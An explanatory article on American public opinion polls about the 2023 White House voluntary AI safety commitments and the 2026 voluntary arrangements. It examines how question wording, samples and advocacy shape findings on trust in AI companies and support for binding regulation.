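# Public Opinion Polling on the White House Voluntary AI Commitments and Self-Regulation

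## The voluntary pledges of 2023 and how polls measure views of them

On 21 July 2023, seven American AI companies pledged to the White House that they would follow eight safety practices. The White House called these pledges voluntary commitments, and there was no penalty for breaking them. Pollsters were asking Americans about AI companies that summer, and campaigners soon cited the results as evidence that the public wanted legislation instead. The argument came back in 2026, when the Trump administration also settled on voluntary arrangements with the industry.

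Self-regulation means that companies set and police their own rules, with no legal duty to do so. Binding regulation means legal rules with penalties for breaking them. The pledges are close to self-regulation, except that a government asked for them and announced them.

### What the companies promised

The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House fact sheet preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), part of an archive of AI policy documents. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), lists eight commitments. In plainer words, the companies said they would:

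1. test models by having staff and outside experts try to make them misbehave ("red-teaming"), on dangers such as weapons, hacking, self-copying and bias;
2. work toward sharing information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and disloyal insiders;
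4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. give users a way to tell when sound or images come from AI, for example a watermark;
6. publish reports on what major new models can do, where they fail and what they are fit for;
7. give priority to research on harms to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

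Some of the pledges are much firmer than others. An outsider could check whether a company has a reward scheme for reporting flaws, but it is far harder to say what would count as failing to "prioritize" research. The pledges about particular models covered only models more powerful than those on the market in July 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, so they mostly excluded products people were already using.

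The Biden administration described the pledges as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and wrote that managing AI's risks would take new laws, oversight and enforcement. The companies intended the pledges to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House again called the pledges a "bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Congress did not follow the pledges with binding legislation, and they remained in place after the Biden administration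 ended.

### Whether the pledges had any force

Some members of Congress welcomed the pledges as a first step and asked for enforceable guardrails. There is a reasonable case that the pledges were already enforceable, and the law firm Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* makes it most fully. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, even if the company made the promise voluntarily. The FTC has brought many cases against firms that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy schemes, and the states have nearly identical powers. Senior officials of all seven companies affirmed the pledges in public at the White House, and several companies repeated them on their own websites. On this view, a company that promised outside testing and did none would have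 deceived its customers.

BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs self-regulation schemes for industry, made the same point more briefly in a comment for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It has an obvious interest in the idea that voluntary promises can be enforced. FTC staff also supported this point, writing in January 2024 that companies selling access to AI models must keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", though they were mainly discussing what companies do with customers' data.

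The argument has limits, and Kelley Drye concedes most of them. The FTC can hold a company only to what it promised, and much of the wording is vague. Consumer law also does not supply commitments the companies left out, such as a pledge about their training data. The FTC's enforcement power has little effect if the agency chooses not to use it. "Non-binding" is therefore a fair description of the pledges, but "unenforceable" goes too far, and a pollster who used it in a question would be taking a side.

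In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on each, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item independently, and the whole team settled disagreements. The average score was just over 50%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after most of the others, scored lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

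These scores measure visible compliance. A company that protects its model weights well but doesn't disclose how gets a zero, even though there are decent security reasons not to disclose it. Only the sixth pledge required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and their main criticism is that nobody set up a way to monitor the pledges or report the results to the public. Scores can also be too high. Wang and colleagues point out that several companies got full marks on watermarking because they make no audio or image models. The scores don't show whether a company acted because of its pledge or would have done the same without it.

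The timing matters more than the exact scores for interpreting the polls. People surveyed in the summer of 2023 could not have known how the companies would behave. They were judging promises a few weeks old, mostly based on what they already thought about technology companies.

### The return of voluntary arrangements in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review scheme. Developers could let the government examine models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing. Leading companies agreed to the scheme in early August, but the government did not publish it (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).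 On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (later reports list SpaceX instead of xAI) signed the White House Accord, which calls for stronger internal controls, outside audits and oversight by an independent board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Under a timetable that followed in December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

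The 2026 arrangements differ from the 2023 pledges because Biden's officials also asked for legislation, while Trump, as Duball reported, continued to oppose federal legislation. A poll question that makes people choose between voluntary promises and law therefore fits the politics of 2026 fairly well, but it would not have reflected the White House's position in 2023.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

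A pollster can ask whether people trust AI companies, whether they approve of the pledges, or whether they want the pledges made law. Commentators often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to all three.

Suppose that in a poll of 1,000 adults, 700 say they do not trust AI companies to handle safety and 550 say they approve of the pledges. Those add up to 1,250, so at least 250 people must have said both. The two views are compatible, because someone who distrusts a company may be glad to have its promises on the record, just as people ask an unreliable builder for a written quote.

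Distrust of AI companies does not necessarily mean support for a law regulating them. Many Americans also distrust Congress, and a person can expect companies to cut corners while also expecting legislators to write bad rules. Someone who trusts today's companies may still want a law to bind less scrupulous firms that enter the industry later.

Approval of the pledges is perhaps the hardest of the three to interpret. People who approve may want the pledges made law because they are good rules, or may see no need for a law because the companies have already agreed to them. Disapproval is just as ambiguous, since it can come from respondents who think the pledges are too weak or from those who think the White House should have left the companies alone.

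Even a respondent who clearly wants binding regulation of AI is not necessarily asking Congress to enact the eight pledges. "Regulate AI" might bring to mind chatbots for children, lost jobs or faked videos, and the pledges cover some of these barely or not at all.

Polls about "self-regulation" are hard to interpret because the term has more than one meaning. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) uses "industry self-regulation" to mean a scheme with published standards and an independent body that checks on members. Most respondents probably take it to mean something closer to companies judging their own conduct. If 80% of them reject that, they have not rejected independent audits, nor have they judged the pledges unless the pollster mentioned them.

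Many respondents may never have heard of the 2023 voluntary pledges, so pollsters have to explain them before asking about them, and respondents then react to the explanation. Telling respondents that "leading companies have agreed to independent safety testing" would produce different answers from telling them that "companies have made promises with no penalty for breaking them," although both descriptions are accurate.

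### Who answers, and what the question lets them say

Most polls on this subject use online panels, which come in two kinds. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for small rewards. The pollster weights their answers, counting some people more than others, so that the sample resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting corrects only for traits the pollster measures, and people who volunteer for online surveys may well differ from the rest of the population in how they feel about technology. Some also click through carelessly to collect the reward.

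Pollsters recruit people for a probability panel at random, usually from a list of postal addresses, so nobody can volunteer. Many of those invited still refuse, and the results still need weighting, but random selection gives a sounder basis for the usual margin of error, which is about three percentage points either way for a sample of 1,000. Opt-in pollsters often print a similar figure, which rests on the assumption that weighting has made the sample behave like a random one. Opt-in polls are still worth reading, because a result of 75% to 10% is unlikely to be an artefact of the panel alone, although 48% to 44% might be.

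The form of the question can easily matter more than the panel. An agree/disagree item asks people to accept or reject a single statement without presenting the opposing case. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, especially when they have not thought about the subject. If 640 of the 1,000 people in the imaginary poll agree that "the government should require AI companies to keep their safety promises", and 520 agree that "companies should have time to show that voluntary promises work before Congress acts", then at least 160 have agreed with both. A campaigner for regulation and a lobbyist against it can each accurately quote a majority for their side.

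A forced-choice question presents two positions and asks which is closer to the respondent's own view. This removes the tendency to agree with whatever statement is read out and makes people weigh the two positions against each other. But the pollster has to write two statements instead of one, and a carelessly written alternative can decide the result. The two positions may also be compatible. Someone who wants the pledges now and a law later, which was the Biden administration's stated position, has no answer that fits.

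The result also depends on how the pollster treats people who are not sure. Suppose 1,000 people are asked whether Congress should make the pledges law, and 480 say yes, 220 say no and 300 say they are not sure. Support is then 48%, short of a majority. If the pollster leaves out the people who were unsure, support rises to 480 out of 700, or 69%. If the pollster had never offered "not sure" and those 300 people had split evenly, support would have been 63%. Someone writing a press release could also report that supporters outnumber opponents by more than two to one, which is true in the first two cases but false in the third.

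The respondents in the imaginary poll hold the same opinions in each of these versions. To tell which version a headline is based on, a reader needs the poll's toplines, the published list of its exact questions and overall results.

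## Ipsos's polls of 2023 and later surveys by independent pollsters

Ipsos polled 1,000 American adults online about the pledges on 24 July 2023, three days after the White House announced them. It named no outside client. Ipsos's *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards* (2023) covers approval of the pledges, trust in the companies and desire for a law, all within the same sample.

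### The July poll on the pledges

Ipsos published support figures for six of the eight pledges. For most questions it also gave separate results for recent AI users, the 15% of the sample who had used an AI chat or text program in the past month. A dash marks a figure missing from the release.

| | All adults | Recent AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Support testing by insiders and outsiders | 77% | 83% |
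| Support labels on AI-made content | 76% | 80% |
| Support protecting model weights | 72% | 81% |
| Support research on risks to society | 70% | – |
| Support having outsiders find and report flaws | 66% | 83% |
| Support building AI for society's biggest problems | 64% | – |
| Had heard about the pledges | 32% | 63% |
| Trust the companies to keep their commitment | 48% | 67% |
| Want Congress to make the pledges law | 71% | 80% |
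| Think keeping the pledges makes a good future with AI more likely | 69% | 80% |

Support for the individual pledges is high, but they are easy to agree with. Few people object to a company testing its product, and someone who wants AI models tested may not care whether a promise or a law is the reason. The 77% is therefore better evidence of support for testing than for voluntary promises. Two thirds of the sample also had not heard about the pledges before Ipsos described them.

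48% agreed that they trusted tech companies to uphold their commitment to developing AI responsibly, and 42% disagreed. The sample is too small to show that more of the public agreed than disagreed. Ipsos puts the poll's precision at plus or minus 3.8 points, or 5.3 after allowing for the weighting. With the wider interval, the 48% could be anywhere from about 43% to 53%, and the 42% from about 37% to 47%.

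The uncertainty on the six-point lead is about ten points, nearly twice that on either share, because anyone who moves from "agree" to "disagree" lowers one number and raises the other. The true lead could be as large as 16 points, or the companies could be four points behind, so Ipsos was about right to call Americans "split".

The 71% who wanted a law are a clear majority even at the low end of the interval. Not all of them said they distrusted the companies to keep their word. Even if every one of the 42% who withheld their trust wanted a law, another 29% of the sample must have wanted one without saying they distrusted the companies.

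Recent AI users were more likely than the rest of the sample to trust the companies (67% against about 45%, going by Ipsos's totals) and to support a law (80% against about 69%). At least 47% of them must have held both views. The sample included only about 150 AI users, so the smaller gap, on the law, is uncertain. Still, there is no sign that trusting the companies made people less interested in binding them by law.

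### Why trust was 15% in one poll and 48% in another

Ipsos had asked about trust five weeks earlier, with very different results. Ipsos' *Few Americans trust the companies developing AI systems to do so responsibly* (2023) reports that 83% did not trust those companies to act responsibly and 15% did. Republicans (86%), Democrats (81%) and independents (83%) hardly differed. Ipsos surveyed 1,023 adults from 16 to 18 June, before the pledges existed, but published the results on 27 July, the day after its poll on the pledges. A reader who saw only the publication date could easily have mistaken the 83% for a reaction to the White House announcement.

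The wording probably explains most of the gap. In June, people judged whether AI companies would develop the technology responsibly. In July, they judged whether tech companies would uphold a commitment, which is a narrower claim and assumes the companies had made one. The July respondents were also asked to agree or disagree with a favorable statement, which would have raised reported trust. The order of the release suggests they had just gone through a list of sensible safety measures, which may have made the companies seem more responsible.

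The samples differed too. The June respondents came from KnowledgePanel, Ipsos's probability panel, which gives a tablet and an internet connection to people without internet access. For July, Ipsos used opt-in panels and "river" sampling, which recruits people while they browse websites. An excess of AI enthusiasts in the July sample probably doesn't explain the 33-point gap, because Ipsos weighted the sample to match the level of AI chat use in a recent KnowledgePanel survey, and trust was still about 45% among people who hadn't used AI. The weights may have missed other differences, but those alone are unlikely to have produced so large a gap.

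The remaining possible explanation is the news of the pledges, which may have reassured some people, but only 32% had heard about them. Even if none of them had trusted the companies in June and all of them had changed their minds, trust would have risen only to 47%. A real shift in opinion of that size in five weeks is hard to believe.

Ipsos could have settled this by asking each question of a random half of the same sample. Without that test, the June poll is the better guide to general confidence in AI companies because its sample was sounder and its question plainer. Other results from questions that don't mention a promise are closer to the June result than to the July one. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates regulation of advanced AI, found that summer that 82% of voters did not trust tech executives to regulate themselves. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of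 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that in September 2026, 24% of adults had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies and 74% had little or none.

In *Are the latest AI safeguards enough?*, Ipsos brought its two polls together and described trust in companies as low, which fits its June result much better than its July one. It also concluded that Americans wanted the agreements to be "more than simply voluntary".

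### Distrust of the government as a regulator

In the June poll, 72% of adults did not trust the federal government to regulate AI. This figure is less useful to campaigners for regulation than the 83% who distrusted the companies, but both figures come from the same respondents. At least 55% of the sample must therefore have distrusted both the companies and the government.

The parties differed far more over the government than over companies. Ipsos found that 88% of Republicans distrusted the government as a regulator, compared with 72% of independents and 53% of Democrats. Republicans therefore distrusted the government about as much as they distrusted companies, while Democrats distrusted companies much more than the government.

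As with trust, the change of question and sample may partly explain why 71% wanted a law five weeks later. But a person may also think federal agencies are slow or captured by industry and still prefer a rule that courts can enforce to no rule at all. *Common Ground 2026* (2026), a set of surveys from a University of Maryland program, offers some support for this. The researchers asked people in battleground states and districts about a new federal agency that would monitor AI programs and enforce regulation, and at least 66% of Republicans favored it everywhere they asked. Those respondents heard a description of what the agency would do, which may be more appealing than "the federal government" in the abstract.

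For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle of RAND, a research organization, surveyed 2,000 adults through RAND's panel in March and April 2025. They first asked how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 78% chose six or higher, including 48% who chose ten. They then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. Respondents could choose one answer: the US government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, a foreign government, no oversight necessary, or none of the above.

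"None of the above" was the most common answer. Among the other options, the two kinds of partnership were the most popular, while private firms and the US government received moderate support. People who cared more about monitoring were less likely to pick private firms and more likely to pick a multinational partnership.

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. That may be right for many respondents, but Ipsos's 55% suggests that some people had considered the candidates and trusted none of them. Operating an AI system is also different from regulating one, and a person could want private firms to run the models under strict federal law. The study did not ask people to choose between voluntary and mandatory rules, and the closest option to self-regulation, "private firms," is a weak proxy for it.

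*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) reported a similar preference in October 2026. Respondents most trusted independent experts outside both the government and the AI industry to regulate AI. Navigator is a progressive polling project, so it is less neutral than the other pollsters here, but this finding does little to support the usual progressive preference for federal agencies.

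### Whether voluntary promises weaken demand for law

If companies volunteer to behave better, the public may stop asking for rules. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this idea in experiments on environmental policy with ordinary citizens, activists and government officials. The activists included 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and people who had signed a petition on climate change.

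Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) give the exact questions in *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* On plastic packaging, for instance, respondents read an argument for banning plastic food and drink containers (harm to the environment) and an argument against (higher food prices), then said whether the government should ban them. Next they imagined that all manufacturers had voluntarily raised the recycled content of their containers, to at least 70% in a deep version of the promise and 30% in a shallow version, and answered again. Finally they imagined that only half the manufacturers had done this while the rest did nothing, and answered a third time. The other issues were bluefin tuna, fuel efficiency, genetically modified food, insecticides and wind turbines.

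Fairly modest voluntary programs reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, and the effect was strongest when the whole industry took part. In simulations by Malhotra (2019), the side favoring regulation won 68% of contests when there was no self-regulation, 16% when every company made a shallow promise, and 4% when every company made a deep one. These percentages are shares of simulated contests, not levels of support among respondents. Once every company had promised something, promising more gained them little, and Malhotra concluded that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective".

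This is a reason to take the preemption worry seriously for the AI pledges, though the experiments don't apply directly. Respondents imagined companies that had carried out their programs, whereas the AI companies had only promised to, and 42% of Ipsos's July sample did not trust them to follow through. The proposed laws in the experiments were also much stricter than the voluntary steps. A ban on plastic containers, for example, goes well beyond using recycled content. Ipsos asked about turning the same promises into law, which is easier to support because a company that keeps its word would have little new to do.

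The breadth of industry participation is harder to judge. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 were a small part of the industry but included its best-known names. If a pollster or politician says that "the leading AI companies" have agreed to something, many listeners may think the whole industry has agreed to it. According to the experimental results, that impression is the most likely to lower demand for legislation.

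Ipsos's 71% does not rule out such an effect, because everyone in the July poll was asked about the pledges, leaving no comparison group. Support for legislation might have been 80% or 65% among people who had never been told about them. A proper test would ask a random half of the sample about an AI safety law without mentioning the companies' promises, and the other half after describing them. Malhotra also argued that the results make outside auditing more important, provided that auditors tell the public what they find. The audits in the 2026 Accord could serve that purpose only if their results were made public.

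### Demand for regulation in 2026

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked people to judge how much the government had done to regulate AI, and offered answers on both sides as well as a middle one, which makes the question better balanced than most. In February and March 2026, 65% of 1,330 adults chose "too little", 26% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much", according to the center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. Majorities of both Democrats (77%) and Republicans (53%) chose "too little".

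Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a figure of 68% for a second wave in June and July. The center estimates that the figure rose 2.5 points, with a range from a fall of about two to a rise of about seven, so opinion may not have moved. For independents in the first wave, the press release gives 72% for "too little" and the toplines give 61%. The difference may arise because the toplines count people who did not state a party as independents. Even so, the group in the toplines was only 162 people.

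As in Ipsos's July poll, some people who were enthusiastic about AI still wanted regulation. Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 43% of people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive thought the government had done too little. In the summer wave, 63% of heavy users held that view, compared with 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month. In 2023, AI users had been more supportive of regulation than non-users, but the group of users had since changed. They made up 15% of adults in July 2023, while by mid-2026 about four in five adults reported using AI in some form in the past month.

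Annenberg did not ask people to choose between voluntary and mandatory rules. Respondents could answer "too little" whether they thought the White House should have pressed the companies for firmer promises or wanted a licensing law. Several other pollsters found majorities for "more" regulation that autumn, which is ambiguous in the same way. In Navigator Research's poll, 66% wanted more and 12% wanted less. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, reported a similar majority from a University of Southern California survey, along with distrust of large technology companies in both parties. According to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), Ipsos, polling for Reuters, found that most voters wanted the government to write new regulations, which are harder to confuse with company promises.

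MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, a regular survey for a Harvard research center, wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. An agency with regulatory power is very different from self-regulation, but the figure alone doesn't show what alternative respondents were rejecting. The result would be evidence about voluntary rules if the alternative was company self-policing, but mostly about partisanship if it was an agency controlled by one party.

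The AP-NORC poll of October 2026 has even less to do with the choice between voluntary commitments and law. In it, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which carries the Associated Press report. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Neither question, as reported, covered how to address these concerns, so a supporter of the White House's voluntary approach could share both and argue for company audits as the solution. Few respondents thought either major party had an advantage in handling AI, so distrust of politicians on the subject had persisted since 2023.

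Quinnipiac University Poll asked the clearest question on compulsion: whether people supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. 86% said yes and 9% said no. Because the question mentions slower development, it is harder to agree with than a simple call for safety. But it doesn't offer a voluntary alternative, so respondents couldn't say that companies should first adopt the standards themselves. Respondents also couldn't have been reacting to the 2026 Accord, because Quinnipiac finished interviewing its 1,202 adults on 27 September, two days before Trump announced the agreement, according to the dates in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

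## The AI Policy Institute's polls on company self-regulation

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) has asked Americans about self-regulation more directly than the independent pollsters have, but it has a stake in the results. Daniel Colson founded it to press for policies against catastrophic risks from AI. It launched on 9 August 2023 with a poll and a press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. In the release, AIPI wrote that the field lacked an organization to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and that it meant to "pressure lawmakers to take action". It also conceded that voters cared less about AI than about other political issues.

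An advocacy group can still pay for a sound poll, and AIPI hired YouGov, an established polling company, to run its first one. AIPI's advocacy is more likely to affect which questions it asks, how it words them and which answers it puts in the press release.

### The July 2023 poll

YouGov surveyed 1,001 registered voters online from 18 to 21 July 2023. The White House announced the pledges on 21 July, after the survey had begun. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls that AI Impacts updated until January 2024, covers 24 items from the survey, and none of them mentions the pledges. The list is a summary and could omit a question, but AIPI would have had to write any question about the pledges before they were announced. The poll is therefore almost certainly not evidence of whether people approved of them.

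In the best-known result, 82% of respondents agreed that "Tech company executives can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry", and 13% disagreed. AIPI's press release fairly paraphrased this as 82% who "don't trust tech executives to regulate AI". The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* described the 13% as people who trusted the executives, though rejecting a blunt statement of distrust is not quite the same as trusting someone. Axios' *Exclusive poll*, the first report of the results, used the 82% to support the claim that voters preferred federal regulation to self-regulation, which a question about trust can't show.

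AIPI also asked the same respondents whether they preferred government regulation or industry self-regulation. After reading brief arguments, 57% preferred government regulation and 18% preferred self-regulation, according to AI Impacts. Since 82% agreed that executives couldn't be trusted, at least 25% of the sample must have agreed with that statement but not chosen government regulation. The lead of more than three to one is still large, and it is much better evidence about self-regulation than the 82%. AIPI left this result out of both press releases it issued that week.

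Voters were less sure about creating a federal agency to regulate AI than about whether to trust tech executives. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reported that 56% supported such an agency, 14% opposed one and 30% were unsure. Only about 5% had no view on whether executives could be trusted. Forming an opinion about tech executives is easier than judging a new agency, which requires thinking about what the agency would do.

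Two days after the launch, the AI Policy Institute released the results on specific policies. A majority of respondents, 64%, supported a package that would license organizations producing advanced AI, evaluate their models for safety and require independent audits, while 13% opposed it. Someone who wanted audits but not licenses had to accept or reject all three. Requiring developers to show that advanced models are safe before releasing them had 65% support, with 11% opposed.

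One of these proposals closely resembles the fifth pledge, on identifying AI-made content. In AIPI's poll, 76% of voters supported requiring AI-generated images to carry proof of their origin. A few days later, Ipsos found that 76% of adults supported the companies' promise to label AI content. The samples and questions differ, so the exact match is a coincidence, but there is no sign that making the measure mandatory reduced support.

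AIPI was also a little careless with its numbers. Its launch release gives the share of voters who believe AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% in one place and 86% in another. It also reports that 72% want to slow AI down and 8% want to speed it up, but AI Impacts lists two separate questions, one with a split of 72% to 12% and the other 82% to 8%. AIPI seems to have taken one number from each. These discrepancies don't change the overall picture, but they are a good reason to check the toplines before quoting a press release.

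### How much of the 82% came from the wording

The statement about executives includes no reason to trust companies, such as their technical knowledge. Respondents who agreed with it without thinking about it would have been counted as distrustful.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) later repeated the statement word for word in its *AIPI Survey*, dated 3 May with no year. The year is almost certainly 2024, because AIPI's first poll was in July 2023 and this survey was weighted to the 2020 election result, which a pollster would normally have replaced by May 2025. This time 73% agreed, 14% disagreed and 12% were not sure. Republicans (80%) were more likely to agree than Democrats (72%) or independents (70%).

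The May survey also gives a rough check on automatic agreement. Shortly before the statement about executives, respondents were asked whether they agreed that it didn't matter to them if AI had generated something they were reading or watching. Only 24% agreed, and 66% disagreed. Anyone who was agreeing with everything must be among that 24%. Even if all of them are excluded, at least 49% of the sample agreed that executives couldn't be trusted, more than three times the 14% who disagreed. The check is only rough because some people agree automatically only with statements that sound plausible. Still, the wording probably enlarged the majority rather than created it. Ipsos's June 2023 poll supports the same conclusion with a different question.

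Agreement was nine points lower in May 2024, and the wording cannot explain the drop because it had not changed. Chance is not a very good explanation either. AIPI reported margins of error of 3.3 points for the first poll and 4.9 for the later one, which would make a difference of up to about six points unsurprising.

A rise in "not sure" answers, from about 5% to 12%, accounts for most of the drop in agreement, while disagreement rose by only a point. Among people who gave an opinion, agreement was 86% in the first poll and 84% in the later one. So the polls show little sign that voters had come to trust the executives. The later survey may have displayed the "not sure" option more prominently, or reached people who were less interested in the subject. AIPI used YouGov in 2023 and recruited through other web panels in 2024.

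There is some evidence of a broader shift. Agreement that it would be a good thing if AI progress stopped or slowed significantly fell from 62% in the first survey to 50% in the second. But the share who felt afraid of AI barely changed, from 55% to 53%. Because the date and the panel both changed, these results can't distinguish a change in public opinion from a change in who answered. AIPI later reported that YouGov had repeated some of its questions in 2023 and obtained similar results. That makes the panel a less likely explanation, though it doesn't rule it out for this statement.

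### Self-regulation against mandatory rules

AIPI's later polls relied more on forced-choice questions. In June 2024, it presented 1,481 voters with four approaches to AI, ranging from pausing the technology to letting companies develop it freely. AIPI's *New Poll* reports that 80% preferred mandatory safety measures, with a government board certifying new models before release. It also reports that 24% preferred companies to regulate themselves and face prosecution if their models were used for illegal purposes.

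Those two figures add up to 104%, so they cannot be shares of a single choice among four options. AIPI did not explain this in the release. It may have tested the approaches in pairs, as it did two years later. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the results of three such pairs: mandatory guardrails beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, guardrails beat a temporary ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%, and the ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%. Support for no regulation was therefore 8% or 17%, depending on the alternative. If AIPI used the same design in 2024, the 80% and the 24% may come from different pairs. Alternatively, it may have let people approve of more than one approach. Either way, quoting the result as a vote of 80% to 24% would be a mistake.

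The June 2026 survey is more useful because the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) published its full wording. AIPI surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June, just over a week after President Trump's executive order on voluntary model reviews. Its report on the survey, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), groups eight questions as tests of support for federal oversight.

| What respondents considered | For oversight | For the alternative, or opposed |
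|---|---|---|
| Mandatory guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
| A focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
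| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% |

The question on required or voluntary review comes closest to the policy dispute of 2026. Under the voluntary option, companies "could choose to let the federal government test their most advanced models". Under the required option, they would have to submit the models before releasing them to the public. Both policies are described plainly, and 62% of Republicans and 70% of Democrats chose required review. Younger voters were less sure. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) reports that among those aged 18 to 34, 50% supported required review, 28% supported voluntary review and 22% were unsure.

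AIPI's question on standards gave respondents an argument for each side, that companies understand the technology best and that the government should have a stronger role because the risks could affect the public and national security. The company-led option would have companies write their own standards and judge whether they were meeting them. Respondents could not choose company standards with independent auditors, an option closer to what the White House Accord would propose that September.

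Unlike the sample as a whole, Black voters split almost evenly between government-led and company-led standards, 41% to 40%. The sample included only 185 Black voters, so the true split could be quite different. AIPI's report stresses how consistent the results are across parties and ages but doesn't discuss this difference.

AIPI presents the range from 59% to 78% as evidence that support for oversight survives changes of wording, which is partly right, but the questions also concern different policies. The lowest figure, 59%, comes from a question that describes the government "working with major AI companies" to test models before release, with no stated requirement that companies take part. Someone who liked the existing voluntary cooperation could easily have supported this, and AIPI would have counted that person as a supporter of oversight. However, at least 24% of the sample both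 supported this testing and preferred required review.

The eight results are also less independent than they look. AIPI's description of its method mentions split-sample experiments, in which different people see different wordings, but its crosstabs show that nearly the whole sample answered at least six of the eight questions, one after another. Someone who has just supported a formal review may answer a similar question the same way to be consistent. Respondents had also read about cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks before they were asked to choose between voluntary and required review.

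### Whether AIPI's wording steers the answers

AI Impacts labels AIPI a "pro-caution advocacy organization" in its list of polls, and an advocacy group can steer a poll without writing anything false. AIPI wrote that its 2026 survey paired each option "against its strongest objection", but the question on voluntary review included no objections to either option. In the question comparing guardrails with no regulation, the guardrails option mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, and neither option mentioned costs or slower innovation. YouGov's 2023 check doesn't answer this criticism because it used AIPI's wording, so any slant in the questions would remain even with a better panel.

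Letting an opponent help write the questions is a better test, and AIPI did this in a 2024 California poll on SB 1047. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to prepare safety plans. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue developers if they neglected those plans and their model caused serious harm.

The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) includes AIPI's first poll on the bill, dated 9 July. It found 59% in support, 20% opposed and 22% unsure. The question gave both sides' arguments, but not equally well. In its wording, supporters warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons, while opponents worried about innovation and small developers and accused supporters of "fear mongering", which makes the opponents sound ill-tempered. Another AIPI poll in early August found 65% in favor and 25% against.

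The California Chamber of Commerce then promoted a poll with nearly the opposite result. Rosenblatt (2024) reported in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* that 28% of 1,005 likely voters supported the bill and 46% opposed it. In the question, he warned of fines of "tens of millions of dollars" for "small startup companies" that failed to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", added that companies might leave California, and gave no argument in favor of the bill. Just before this question, respondents had read that AI could bring the state up to 11 million new jobs.

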